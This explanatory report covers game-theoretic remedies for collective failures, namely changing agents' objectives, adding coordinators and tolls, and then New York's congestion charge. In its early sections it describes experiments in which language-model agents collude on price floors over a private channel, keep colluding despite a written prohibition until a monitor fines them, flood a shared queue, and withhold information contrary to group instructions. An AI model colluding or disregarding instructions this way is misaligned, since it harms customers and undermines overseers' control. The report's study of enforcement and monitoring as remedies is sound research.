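# Preventing Collective Failures: Changing Each Agent's Objective or Adding a Coordinator

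## What is a collective failure, and what are the two ways to prevent one?

A collective failure occurs when the members of a group, each pursuing its own task or goal, bring about an outcome that is worse for the group than another it could have reached. Traffic jams and overfished lakes are examples. The members may be drivers, firms or computer programs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls them all agents. Designers can prevent such failures in two broad ways. They can change what each agent stands to gain or lose by an action, or they can leave the agents' goals alone and add a coordinator outside the agents that assigns tasks, orders actions, sends signals or makes decisions.

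*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a recent case from the AI company Anthropic's experiments on groups of language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts with little supervision. In one experiment, the agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with background programs that polled 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Polling this often would have helped a single agent, but it was useless once they all did it. The problem arose partly because copies of one model tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code exactly the same name.

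### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simpler case in 1920. Drivers want to get from a suburb to a railway station. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. While anyone is still on the wide road, x is below 1, so that driver would save time by switching. Everyone therefore ends up on the narrow road, and each trip takes one hour.

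That pattern is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. What an agent gets out of an outcome is its payoff, and in this case the payoff is a cost in time. The social cost is the sum over all drivers. With a share x on the narrow road it comes to

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then pay 1/2, the other half pay 1, and nobody is worse off than before. But the even split does not last. Any driver on the wide road could halve the trip by switching, and has no reason to count the delay that the switch imposes on everyone else.

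The price of anarchy measures the loss as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, according to the history in Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. In 2002, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 for road networks of any size if the cost of each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, so Pigou's two roads reach the maximum for such networks.

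The drivers' loss depends heavily on how many of them there are. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, trace the ratio on Pigou's network as traffic grows. It stays at 1 until demand reaches half the level in the example, rises to 4/3, and then falls back towards 1. With twice the example's traffic, total travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 7/4 under the best split, a ratio of only 8/7. Cominetti and colleagues report that studies of Boston, London and New York found a similar rise and fall, so the worst-case ratio is a poor estimate of the loss on an ordinary day.

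### Incentive failure and miscoordination

The drivers on the wide road have a reason to spoil the better plan. The prisoner's dilemma reduces that situation to two agents who each cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the row agent's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

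Suppose an agent believes that the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p on average and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This is an incentive failure (also called a social dilemma), a collective failure in which an agent gains by acting against the group's interest.

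The stag hunt looks much the same on paper. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hunting stag is worth 4p here and hunting hare is again worth 2p + 1, so stag is the better choice whenever p is above 1/2. The game has two equilibria, with payoffs of (4, 4) and (1, 1), and doubt about each other keeps the hunters at the worse one. This is miscoordination, in which agents would accept a better joint plan but do not settle on it. In an incentive failure, by contrast, an agent would gain by being the only one to leave the best joint plan. A prisoner would gain 1 by doing so, whereas a stag hunter would lose 1.

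*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the source of the matrix, counts the stag hunt as a social dilemma too. Its definition requires mutual cooperation to yield more than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating) or fear (defecting is safer if the other defects). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. A game with only greed is usually called Chicken, and one with only fear is called a stag hunt (*Fairness over Equality*, 2026). This report puts the stag hunt in a separate class because fear is easier to remedy than greed.

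Agents can often avoid miscoordination just by communicating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that if agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. They use "miscoordination" a little more narrowly, for agents with the same or nearly the same objectives. Their example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side is safe as long as everyone chooses the same one. To test a version of this, they trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Untrained models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a good rule.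 An announcement would have helped them, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that hears a promise to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting.

The request counts alone do not show which kind of failure jammed the job queue. If the agents would have followed a rota once they had one, the failure was miscoordination, and Anthropic's suggested remedy, a central forum for agreeing on practices and protocols, should be enough. If an agent could still get more jobs through by secretly polling out of turn, an agreement would not be enough on its own. Anthropic allows for this, and adds that a forum's success depends on how the agents are prompted and motivated.

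Whether an outcome is a collective failure also depends on who belongs to the group. In a pricing game from the same experiments, between three and eight sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. This was a success for the sellers, and it is a collective failure only if the group includes the customers. In that case, preventing it means stopping some of the agents from cooperating.

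Agents can also fail where, in theory, self-interest alone would have prevented the failure. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, four agents, each with the goal of keeping its own electricity supply going, draw on a shared energy reserve that partly refills. When energy was scarce, agents from all three model families in the study ran the reserve down and damaged their own later supply. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have kept the reserve going if they gave each round's service 95 per cent of the weight of the round before, so no equilibrium forced the agents to run it down. Judging by the path of the reserve, the agents were short-sighted and behaved like far more impatient users, though the path cannot show how the models reasoned.

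### Changing what an action is worth

An objective change is any change to an agent's costs or rewards. A designer can make an internal change, which alters the agent itself through its training reward or its instructions. The designer can instead use a charge, which keeps the agent's goal the same but changes its payoff from outside through a toll, fine, subsidy or payment.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff that the whole team shares. An internal change lowers α. If the team's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is the sum of the two prisoners' private payoffs, defecting always adds 1 to the agent's own payoff and subtracts 1 from the team's, so cooperating is the better choice once α falls below 1/2. A charge leaves α unchanged and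 adds a transfer that depends on what the agents do. With fully selfish prisoners, any certain fine above 1 for defecting makes cooperating the better choice.

The two methods also fail under different conditions. A changed objective affects only the agents that have it, so an agent with α below 1/2 gets 0 when it meets an unchanged agent, which gets 3. A fine applies to any agent within reach, whatever its goals, but someone has to detect the defection. If inspectors catch half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2. Inspection is part of the oversight burden, which is the work of specifying, observing, checking and correcting that people must do to keep a system acceptable.

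A written prohibition is an internal change, though it can look like a law. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, borrow a distinction between norms and rules from the study of human institutions. A norm states who must or must not do what, and under which conditions. A rule adds an "or else", such as a fine. A prompt that forbids an act is a norm, so it holds only as far as the agent's training or its other aims favour obedience.

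A companion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Pairs of language-model agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products, and could collude by taking one product each. Without restraints, severe collusion appeared in 50 per cent of 90 runs. A written constitution in the prompt that forbade collusion did not reliably reduce it. When a program monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension, the rate fell to 5.6 per cent. This is good evidence that enforcement reduced collusion in a way the prompt did not. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fines alone, because suspension removes a firm from the market and the agents also received a notice of their standing every round.

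### Adding a coordinator

A coordinator is a person, program or rule, separate from the agents, that assigns, orders, signals or decides. Examples include a traffic light and a scheduler that gives each agent in the job queue its own slot. A coordinator is called an orchestrator if it is a language-model agent that hands out tasks to other agents. A mediator is a third party that agents may delegate their choice to.

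How much power a coordinator needs depends on the failure. In the stag hunt, it only has to tell everyone to hunt stag. On Pigou's roads, drivers assigned to the wide road will switch to the other one if a dispatcher merely recommends the even split, so the dispatcher needs the authority to assign roads. That authority raises a question of fairness, because half the drivers travel for twice as long as the others. Swapping the two halves each day would bring everyone's average travel time to 3/4.

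A coordinator can be as simple as a written procedure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) compared such a procedure with a small bonus, in a game where ten copies of a model need pieces of information from one another. The sender neither gains nor loses by sending a piece, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17 per cent of what perfect play achieves. It reached 95 per cent when a program answered all requests in its place, so it was able to do the work but was withholding information. The procedure told agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once. The bonus, tested separately, was paid for each piece sent and was worth a tenth as much as a task. The bonus raised o3's output by 191 per cent and the procedure raised it by 83 per cent. For GPT-5-mini, the procedure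 helped more, raising output by 99 per cent compared with 75 per cent for the bonus.

No agent in this game gains by withholding, so someone looking only at the payoffs would diagnose miscoordination and add a procedure to fix it. For o3, a procedure would have been the weaker choice. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models become more capable, but Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its score. Yadav and colleagues tested only eight models, all from 2025, which is too few to settle the matter.

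### Measures that do both

Many real measures do not fit neatly into either category. They can be classified by whether they change what an action is worth to the agent (changing the objective) or who decides and in what order (adding a coordinator).

| Measure | What an action is worth | Who decides, and in what order |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward for the group's total | Changes, inside the agent | Stays the same |
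| Fine for defecting | Changes, from outside | Stays the same |
| Rota for the job queue | Stays the same | Changes |
| Toll on the narrow road | Changes | Drivers still choose, but an authority sets the price |
| Contract | Changes, through payments that depend on actions | Agents settle terms before they act, and someone enforces them |
| Market for queue slots | Changes, through the price | The market's rules decide who gets each slot |

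A toll mostly works by changing each driver's objective through a charge, since the driver still chooses the road. A market is closer to an even mixture of changing objectives and adding a coordinator, because the bids set a price and the same procedure assigns the slots.

A single measure can sometimes both change agents' objectives and act as a coordinator. Christodoulou and colleagues study coordination mechanisms that raise the cost of using a road once its traffic passes a threshold. They note that the added cost can be read as a toll that varies with traffic, and that a steep enough increase amounts to access control, which limits how many cars can enter per unit of time. On Pigou's network, capping the narrow road at half the traffic reduces the average travel time to the ideal 3/4 of an hour. They assume that drivers treat the road beyond the cap as infinitely slow and stay away.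 On a real road, somebody would have to decide which drivers get in. If anyone may wait at the barrier, drivers will probably keep joining the line until the wait uses up the half hour they hoped to save, and the average travel time, including the wait, will return to one hour.

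## How do tolls correct selfish choices?

A toll can keep as many drivers off the narrow road as a queue at its entrance does. Queueing wastes drivers' time, whereas whoever collects the toll can spend the money or give it back. Finding the right price for each road is difficult.

### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose that a road carries traffic x and that each trip on it takes ℓ(x) hours. The drivers' total time is then x · ℓ(x). A little more traffic raises that total at the rate

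d/dx [x · ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x).

The term ℓ(x) is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver already takes into account. The term x · ℓ′(x) is the delay to everyone else. It multiplies ℓ′(x), how much the extra traffic slows each trip, by x, the amount of traffic slowed. The marginal-cost toll charges each driver x · ℓ′(x).

On Pigou's narrow road, ℓ(x) = x, so ℓ′(x) = 1 and the toll, measured in hours, is x. The wide road always takes an hour, so its toll is zero. A driver on the narrow road now spends x hours travelling and pays a toll worth another x hours, so the two roads are equally attractive when 2x = 1. Half the drivers then take each road, and the average travel time falls from 1 hour to the ideal 3/4. The narrow road's toll is 1/2 hour, or $10 if every driver values an hour at $20.

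The same reasoning applies to larger networks. With the tolls in place, drivers move until every route in use between the same two points has the same marginal cost. Shifting a little traffic between routes then cannot lower total travel time, and if each road's total time x · ℓ(x) is a convex function, no larger shift can lower it either. Calculating a road's toll requires only that road's cost function and traffic.

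The toll alone does not make drivers better off. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half, while those on the wide road spend an hour, so everyone still bears a cost of 1, as before the toll. The gain is all in the revenue, which is 1/4 per driver. If the authority divides it equally among all drivers, whichever road they took, everyone's net cost falls to 3/4. Drivers gain nothing if the authority spends the money on something they do not value.

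Drivers can even end up worse off when traffic is light. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that when total traffic r is at most half the level in the example, everyone takes the narrow road with or without the toll, which is already the best arrangement. The toll then only doubles each driver's combined time and payment, from r to 2r. They also cite a proof that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the sum of time and payments in networks where travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic. The case for this toll therefore depends heavily on how the revenue is used.

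The result also requires many users, each too small to affect traffic noticeably. The authority must know every road's cost function and how much drivers would pay to save an hour. It must also be able to charge on any road that needs a toll, whereas a scheme like New York's charges for entering a zone.

### Drivers who value time differently

Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at $30 and the other half at $10. At the even split, the narrow road saves half an hour, which is worth $15 to the first group and $5 to the second. Any toll between those amounts puts the first group on the narrow road and the second on the wide one, and the average time is again 3/4 of an hour. At a toll of $4, some of the second group would join the narrow road until it carried 60 per cent of the traffic. At $18, some of the first group would leave the narrow road until it carried 40 per cent.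 So the authority has some room for error, but it needs to know roughly how the value of time varies among drivers.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) showed in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* that one set of tolls can steer all these drivers at once in a larger network, if all the traffic has the same origin and destination. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, and Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004) extended the result to many origins and destinations.

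The proof by Fleischer and colleagues also gives a way to calculate the tolls with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program's size stays manageable if there are not too many types of user. The proof also shows which traffic patterns tolls can bring about, including any that minimises a function which never falls when traffic on a road rises. An authority could therefore give extra weight to traffic that passes schools, for example, and still find tolls that produce the pattern it wants.

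Robert Dial had found a simpler toll for a slightly different problem. According to Fleischer and colleagues, his weighted version of the marginal-cost toll minimises average travel time when each driver's time counts in proportion to its monetary value. An hour lost by a driver who values time at $30 an hour then counts three times as much as an hour lost by one who values it at $10, which not every city would want. The more general tolls don't require this weighting, but the authority has to calculate them for the whole network at once, using data on its users as well as its roads.

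### When every player matters

The assumption of many small users fails when a few lorries share narrow city streets or a few large jobs share machines. Game theorists model these cases as atomic congestion games. A finite number of players each choose a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. With linear costs, the price of anarchy in these games is 5/2, according to the survey of earlier results in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013). For small users, it is 4/3.

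The marginal-cost toll needs a slight change here. A player on a road with x users delays the other x − 1, so the toll is

(x − 1) · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)).

If the travel time equals the number of cars, a lone driver pays nothing and each of two drivers pays 1. This toll works less well here than before. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) proved that it raises the price of anarchy for linear travel times from 2.5 to 3, which is worse than charging no toll.

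Their worst case has only two drivers, who start in different places and have the same destination. The total travel time is 2 hours without tolls and 6 hours at the worst equilibrium with tolls. In one layout that gives these totals, each driver has a direct road that takes as many hours as there are cars on it. Each can also detour along two side streets, which take an hour each, and then follow the other driver's direct road.

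If both drivers take their direct roads, each trip takes 1 hour. If both make the detour, each is alone on the other's direct road and each trip takes 3 hours. Without tolls, the detours do not last. A driver who returns to the direct road shares it, but the trip takes 2 hours instead of 3. The other driver's trip now takes 4 hours, so that driver returns as well. With tolls, the first driver to return must also pay 1 for delaying the other. Returning then costs 2 + 1 = 3, the same as staying, so neither driver has a reason to move. If each side street took 0.99 hours, the detour would take 2.98 hours and staying would be strictly better than returning, yet the total travel time would still be almost three times the minimum.

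The problem arises because the toll makes each driver's bill rise and fall exactly with the total cost. The best arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, but so is any other arrangement where no driver can lower the total alone. If one driver returns to the direct route from the double detour, the total stays at 6 hours, with trips of 2 and 4 hours. It falls to 2 only when the second driver also returns. Untolled drivers both return because the first ignores the harm to the other. The toll rules out this incentive failure but makes miscoordination possible, which an announcement telling both drivers to go directly would fix.

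### Altruistic players

Fully altruistic drivers would get stuck in the same place without any toll, because they too would look only at the total. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who minimise (1 − β) times their own cost plus β times the total cost. (The weight β on the group corresponds to 1 − α in the earlier formula for mixed motives.) For linear costs they restate a bound that Caragiannis and co-authors had proved, and show with a three-player example that it is exact:

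price of anarchy = (5 + 4β) / (2 + β).

The worst equilibrium can cost 5/2 times the minimum when players are selfish and 3 times the minimum when they are fully altruistic, the same figure as for marginal-cost tolls. But the best equilibrium improves with altruism. It costs at most 2/(1 + β) times the minimum, so full altruism (β = 1) guarantees that some equilibrium achieves the minimum. Chen and colleagues explain that one player's change of plan can affect many others, so more situations are stable when players care about those effects.

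The effect is much stronger when players split a fixed cost. Suppose ten players can share a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 100, and β is 0.9. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 10. A selfish player would switch to the cheap one and pay 1. An altruistic player also considers the group's total, which would rise from 100 to 101 because the other nine would still use the expensive facility. With β at 0.9, that increase of 1 exactly offsets the player's own saving of 9, so all ten can stay.

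Altruism does help in some games. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* reports that it lowers the price of anarchy when there are infinitely many small players. It also helps when each player picks just one resource from a common list. Chen and colleagues give the price of anarchy for these games as 4/(3 + β), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as the level of altruism, β, rises from 0 to 1. This improvement applies only when players make definite choices. If ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random, the expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each used a different machine. Random choice remains an equilibrium however altruistic the players are, because no machine is better on average than another.

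A designer who can make only some agents wholly altruistic, leaving the rest wholly selfish, has a weaker guarantee than one who leaves them all selfish. For linear costs, Chen and colleagues give a general bound of 7 for such mixed groups, but this is an upper limit, and the true worst case may be milder.

### Better tolls for a few players

Different tolls can avoid most of this trouble. Paccagnan and colleagues use a linear program to find the toll at each level of traffic that makes the worst case as good as possible. For a road whose travel time equals the number of cars, their formula gives a toll of about 1.01 for a lone driver and 1.02 for each of two, compared with marginal-cost tolls of 0 and 1. With the new tolls, a driver's travel time and tolls add up to about 6.04 on the three-part detour and about 3.02 after returning to the direct road, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Drivers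 now pay a toll on every part of a detour, even when the roads are empty, and pay hardly more to join an occupied road.

The table gives price of anarchy values, some newly calculated and some taken from earlier research. A local toll depends only on the road's own cost function, while a global toll may also depend on the network's layout and the players' origins and destinations.

| Travel time grows at most with | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best traffic-dependent local toll | Global toll |
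|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| Its square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| Its fourth power | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

Local tolls work almost as well as global ones, and they stay valid when a driver changes destination. Even a toll that doesn't vary with traffic removes much of the loss from selfish choices, at least when travel times don't rise too steeply as traffic increases.

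The marginal rule also does badly when a designer writes the agents' cost functions from scratch. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, compared rules for 20 agents on resources whose total cost grows with the square of the number of users. Compared with the optimised rule, the worst case was 1.49 times as bad when each agent bore its marginal contribution to the cost and 1.24 times as bad when agents split the cost equally. Difference rewards in machine learning are also based on marginal contribution.

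A price of anarchy of 2 may still look poor beside a controller who simply tells every player what to do. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, showed that, in the worst case, such a controller can do no better with any practical algorithm. Finding the cheapest assignment is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most believe that none exists. Getting within a certain factor of the cheapest assignment is equally hard. If every resource has the cost function ℓ, that factor is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

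E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)),

where P is a random number of users that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, and E stands for the average. The top line is the average cost when users turn up independently, and the bottom line is the cost when exactly x of them do. For ℓ(x) = x the ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. Paccagnan and Gairing then constructed taxes whose price of anarchy comes as close to this factor as one likes.

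The proof also suggests a method for the controller, which is to simulate taxed players who adjust their choices by trial and error, then impose the lowest-cost arrangement that comes up along the way. The guarantee also covers real players who learn like this, as long as their average regret (how much better they would have done with the best single fixed choice) shrinks towards zero.

This result is about the hardest cases. A dispatcher would easily solve the two-driver problem, and a clever algorithm may do better than the taxes on many real networks. The worst-case factor is also lower where congestion adds little to the basic cost. For linear costs, it is 1.1 if congestion accounts for at most a tenth of a lone user's cost on any resource.

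The result does not discredit the marginal-cost toll on a busy motorway either. Paccagnan and Gairing note that equilibria approach those of the small-user model as the number of players grows, provided that each player's effect on congestion shrinks towards zero. This condition can fail even with many drivers, for example in a city centre with so little road space that a few vehicles noticeably affect congestion.

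### Adding delay instead of charging money

Christodoulou and colleagues add delays when traffic exceeds a threshold. Their method has to meet a stricter standard than tolls usually do, because the added delay counts towards the total delay and the designer has to fix the rule before knowing how many drivers will come.

On parallel roads, adding a delay that grows smoothly with traffic cannot shorten anyone's trip. With such delays, all the roads in use take equally long at equilibrium. If the delays shift any traffic, at least one road carries more than before. Drivers on that road take at least as long as drivers did originally, and so does everyone else.

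A sudden jump in travel time avoids this problem. Suppose a speed limit makes the narrow road take 1.1 hours whenever more than half the drivers use it. Above that threshold, drivers leave for the wide road. At the threshold, the narrow road takes half an hour, but one more driver would trigger the limit and so gain nothing by switching. The average trip takes 3/4 of an hour, and nobody experiences the delay. For any two parallel roads whose travel times are linear in traffic, Christodoulou and colleagues found that the best jumps lower the price of anarchy from 4/3 to between 1.191 and 1.192. A plain cap on each road's traffic lowers it to 5/4. They left networks other than parallel roads as an open problem. Real traffic also fluctuates, and a few extra drivers would more than double the trip time for everyone on the narrow road.

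Researchers call these schemes "coordination mechanisms", a misleading name because no coordinator assigns roads or tells anyone when to travel. The delay works like a toll, except that drivers can't get the lost time back.

Díaz, Giotis and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays*, use the same name for a scheme that does set an order. It gives users of the same road different delays and can keep the average arbitrarily close to what it would be without the scheme. On the narrow road at the even split, delays would range from almost nothing at the front to an hour at the back, with an average of half an hour. Anyone who switches roads goes to the back, so a driver on the wide road, who already takes an hour, would gain nothing by switching. With many small users, the scheme brings total travel time arbitrarily close to the minimum,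 without tolls or advance knowledge of demand. Someone has to enforce the order, however. Díaz and colleagues suggest traffic lights and access passes for roads, and operating systems' existing priority settings for computer jobs.

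## What has congestion pricing done in real cities?

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The toll is one price for the whole zone, which is much simpler than the road-by-road tolls in the theory. Several research teams have measured its effects.

### The charge

New York City charges its peak congestion rates from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*).

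| Vehicle | Peak charge |
|---|---|
| Car or small van | $9 a day |
| Motorcycle | $4.50 a day |
| Truck or bus, depending on size | $14.40 to $21.60 a day |
| Taxi | $0.75 a trip |
| Ride-hailing car | $1.50 a trip |

At other times the daily rates fall by 75 per cent, to $2.25 for a car. Drivers on low incomes pay half price after their first ten trips in a month, and those who arrive by certain tolled bridges or tunnels get a credit. The highways along the two shores of Manhattan are exempt. The charge for a car was still $9 in November 2026 (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). It is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

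Unlike a marginal-cost toll, New York's charge does not depend on how far people drive inside the zone. A driver who parks at the first garage pays as much as one who circles all day, and someone whose car never leaves the zone pays nothing. The weekday price is also the same at 6 am as in the afternoon rush. When the price does change, few people seem to reschedule their trips. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, found a 5.75 per cent shift in timing around 5 am on weekdays, when the price quadruples, and no shift at the other changes.

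The charge is probably too low as well. Streetsblog NYC (2018) estimated that a car driving three miles in the zone costs other travellers $35 to $50 in lost time, about four or five times the toll. The ideal toll is lower than that estimate, because each car causes less delay once traffic thins out.

### Faster streets in the zone

In the first two months of New York's toll, the average weekday peak speed in the zone was 9.7 miles per hour, up 18 per cent from 8.2 in the months before. Traffic also sped up in most other cities that winter, so Cook and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. They used speeds in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, and attributed the difference between that estimate and the actual speed to the toll. The result is reliable only to the extent that nothing else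 affected New York's traffic alone.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* estimates the effect at 11 per cent and finds little effect on consumer spending or the number of people on foot. The paper's first version, which had a different title, estimated 15 per cent using data only up to February 2025. Later versions use data up to June, so 11 per cent is the better estimate.

Other measures of speed seem to conflict with this. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds fell, while the state's before-and-after figures showed speeds rising. A fall in speed doesn't prove the toll failed, because traffic might have slowed even more without it.

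*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.6 million emergency calls to study the toll's effect on ambulances. It compared travel times just south of 60th Street, the toll boundary, with those just north of it, before and after the toll began. Ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent, and passenger traffic near the boundary fell by about 21 per cent. Around the same time, the fire department told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which could have shortened trips even without the toll. That order applied on both sides of the street, so it does not distort this comparison the way it would a simple before-and-after one.

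Michael Greco, the president of the ambulance workers' union, disputed the result and told Gothamist that response times had been rising slowly for two years. The result and his claim could both be true, because response times can rise across the city while rising less inside the zone. The estimate is most reliable close to 60th Street and may not hold farther downtown.

### Most of the gain is on trips that pay nothing

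Roads outside the zone also became faster. In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose by 16 per cent on roads where at least 80 per cent of earlier traffic had been heading into the zone, such as the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, and by 4 per cent on roads where that share was under 20 per cent.

A small drop in traffic can greatly increase speeds on a road that is close to jamming. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar amounts of traffic, but speeds rose over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, where a few extra cars had been enough to slow everyone down.

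The table gives daily figures for private cars from an interim presentation, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*. The figures are based on a value of $40 per hour for a driver's time and exclude any benefit from spending the revenue.

| | Trips that paid | Trips that did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
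| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average toll | $7.90 | None |
| Net gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

In Pigou's example, drivers gained nothing from the toll until the authority returned the revenue. New York's drivers as a group seem to have gained even before any revenue was returned, although those who paid the toll were worse off. In the example, every driver still made the trip, and delay rose in proportion to traffic. In New York, people can take the subway instead, and delay on crowded roads rises much faster than traffic does.

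The total depends on adding up very small savings. According to Gizmodo, a later version of the paper put the average saving on an unpriced trip at about eight seconds, which still adds up to 461,000 hours a week. Cook and colleagues left out groups of trips whose change in speed was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, the first version put the gain on trips entirely outside the zone at just 1 per cent, so a small error in predicting New York's traffic from other cities' could remove much of the benefit. The estimate for streets inside the zone is much less sensitive to such errors. It is also debatable whether eight seconds is worth anything to a driver.

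### Did traffic move to untolled crossings?

If many drivers had gone around the zone, traffic should have slowed on the roads they switched to. In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues found that speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5 per cent. With data up to June 2025, they found that speeds rose in every area they reported, including the Bronx. This is good evidence against new traffic jams outside the zone, but weaker evidence against diversion itself, since a quiet road can take more cars without traffic slowing down.

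Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, used vehicle counts from the city's traffic recorders instead and reached a different conclusion. Prajapati compared streets in the zone with Manhattan streets further north and estimated that the toll cut hourly traffic by 42 per cent. But only three of the road segments with enough data were inside the zone, and two of those were the two directions of the Williamsburg Bridge approach. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 76 per cent to a rise of 44 per cent, so the data are compatible with no effect. When Prajapati applied the same method as if the toll had started a year earlier, the estimated fall was even larger, at 64 per cent, also with a wide margin of error. Prajapati suspects that changes in which recorders were running explain part of the apparent drop.

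Prajapati also reports that traffic on bridges rose by 25 per cent, and interprets this as drivers switching to untolled crossings. The result is statistically significant, but it averages the Williamsburg Bridge, which leads into the zone, with bridges between upper Manhattan and the Bronx, so it cannot show that drivers switched from one to the other. The speed data are better evidence because they cover the whole region.

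### Air quality

Cook and colleagues found little change in fine-particle pollution when they compared readings from 22 privately owned outdoor sensors in the zone with those from about 800 sensors in other metropolitan areas. But Cornell University researchers estimated that the average daily maximum of fine particles in the zone was 22 per cent lower in the first six months than it would have been without the toll, according to Smart Cities Dive.

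One team measured the daily maximum and the other the daily average, and the maximum can fall a lot while the average hardly moves. To estimate what would have happened without the toll, Cook and colleagues used other cities in the same months, while the Cornell team used a projection. The Cornell estimate of the benefit grew from 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre in the first week to 4.9 in week 20. Traffic sped up almost at once, so it is hard to see why the toll's effect on the air would have grown sixfold. Drivers may have kept adjusting, or the projection may have become less accurate. The comparison with other cities is less prone to that problem, and the toll's effect on air quality is probably small.

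### Who pays and who gains

A driver who pays $7.90 to save 2.8 minutes benefits only if they value an hour of their time at $169 or more. In a January 2026 revision, Cook and colleagues lowered this figure to $153 and estimated the total gain to all drivers at $14.3 million a week or more. Trips into the zone became 8 to 9 per cent faster from both rich and poor neighbourhoods, but the $9 toll is a larger sacrifice for drivers with less money.

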